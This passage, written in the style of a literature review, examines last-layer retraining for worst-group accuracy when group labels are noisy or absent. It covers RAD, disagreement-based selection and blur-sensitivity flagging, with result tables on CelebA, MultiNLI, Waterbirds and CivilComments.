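The last column comes from a theorem in the same paper about a linear classifier with squared loss and unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the four groups are clouds of the same shape whose centres form a parallelogram, that the classes are equally common, and that the two minority groups are equally common. Subsampling and upweighting then have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls steadily as the label error rate rises and matches ERM's when half the labels are wrong. The table's figures are for centres 4 standard deviations apart in both the label's direction and the attribute's direction. In this example, halving the minority's share of the objective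 lowers worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points, so a few wrong labels do limited harm.

The theorem assumes that errors in the group labels are random. It does not cover the case where annotators make more mistakes on unclear images, such as a bird in a marsh. It also assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for the extra variance from subsampling.

### Doing without the group labels

Stromberg and colleagues propose a remedy called Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), which guesses the minority examples instead of relying on labels:

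1. Fit a linear classifier to the features of the unbalanced retraining data with a very strong L1 penalty. This leaves it only a few features, which tend to be the spurious ones.
2. Mark every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example.
3. Fit a new last layer to all the retraining data, multiplying the loss of the marked examples by a constant.

Replacing the L1 penalty in the first step with an L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but hardly changed it on Waterbirds.

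To compare RAD with group balancing, Stromberg and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the attribute labels in the retraining data. Besides the four usual datasets, they used handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the colour fits the label in 90% of images. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy for subsampling and then upweighting, except in the RAD column:

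| Dataset | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Class balancing only | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 82.6 | 83.0 / 82.4 | 78.8 / 78.7 | 74.5 / 73.9 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 / 74.3 | 68.0 / 69.2 | 65.9 / 66.2 | 65.3 / 65.9 | 65.5 / 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Coloured digits | 95.7 / 95.2 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 94.3 / 94.0 | 93.2 / 93.1 | 91.5 / 91.9 | 94.1 |
| CivilComments | 80.7 / 81.1 | 80.4 / 81.0 | 81.1 / 80.9 | 81.3 / 80.7 | 81.6 / 81.5 | 81.6 |
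| Waterbirds | 92.1 / 90.9 | 91.7 / 91.0 | 92.1 / 91.0 | 92.4 / 90.9 | 91.4 / 91.4 | 92.5 |

Subsampling and upweighting decline at similar rates, as the theorem predicts. The damage is largest on CelebA and MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, a 5% error rate in the group labels removes more than half of the benefit of group balancing. Pairs with a negation word make up only 2% of the entailments, so at that error rate about 70% of the pairs labeled as minority-group do not belong to that group.

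As the error rate approaches 50%, the labelled groups become random portions of each class, so group balancing becomes class balancing. The theorem gives ERM as the lower limit only because it assumes equally common classes. CelebA's classes are unequal, so its limit is about 74%, well above the 44.3% for an unbalanced last layer. MultiNLI has equal classes and already reaches its limit at a 20% error rate.

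Waterbirds and CivilComments are poor tests of the effect of group-label errors. The Waterbirds validation data already have equal backgrounds within each class, so flipping group labels at random does not change the balance. On CivilComments, class balancing alone does as well as group balancing, so even correct group labels do not improve results.

The paper's claim that RAD beats methods with group labels when only 5% of the labels are wrong is too strong. At that rate, RAD beats both upweighting and subsampling only on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it beats upweighting but not subsampling, and on MultiNLI it beats subsampling but not upweighting. At 10%, it beats both on CelebA and MultiNLI too. When the labels are correct, using RAD instead of them loses 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI.

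RAD still needs some correct group labels. Stromberg and colleagues tuned every method on a clean half of the validation set. This gave RAD an extra advantage, because they tuned its weight for minority examples but used fixed inverse-frequency weights for group upweighting. The experiments do not show what happens when the tuning labels are also wrong.

### Inferring the groups

Other methods also use a network's behaviour to infer which examples belong to minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues compare a fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training, select the held-out examples on which the two disagree most, and adjust the last layer on those examples. The method reached worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, close to their version of DFR on all but CelebA.

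It is less clear how much of this success comes from finding the minority. Adjusting the last layer on randomly chosen examples gave 91.1%, 80.2%, 80.5% and 65.0%, so selecting disagreements helped substantially only on MultiNLI. Selecting misclassified examples instead worked on some datasets but reached only 62.7% on CivilComments. The last layer could fit almost none of the examples selected there, which suggests that many were mislabelled or too unusual to learn from.

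*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) tested another way to infer the groups of the Waterbirds training set. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the images whose background doesn't match their class, and memorised predictions should be easier to disturb. Kumar blurred every training image and flagged those where blurring changed the fully trained network's prediction. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images, which gave four inferred groups, and balanced these by upsampling while training a new network.

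| | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy averaged over the test set | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The inferred groups therefore gave most of the improvement that true labels would have given. However, the test used one dataset and one random seed, and did not compare the method with other ways of inferring groups. The ERM baseline is also weak, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% by tuning ERM with group labels.

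The method flagged 462 images, but only 169 of them were among the 240 true exceptions. Kumar argues that the false alarms matter little because giving a common image extra weight does little harm. But false alarms also take weight away from the true exceptions. About 256 landbirds on land share a group with the 130 landbirds on water that the method found, so landbirds on water make up about 9% of the objective instead of 25%. This is roughly the same share as when 9% of the group labels are wrong at random. Finding the 54 that the method missed would raise their share to only about 10%, whereas removing the false alarms would restore it to 25%.
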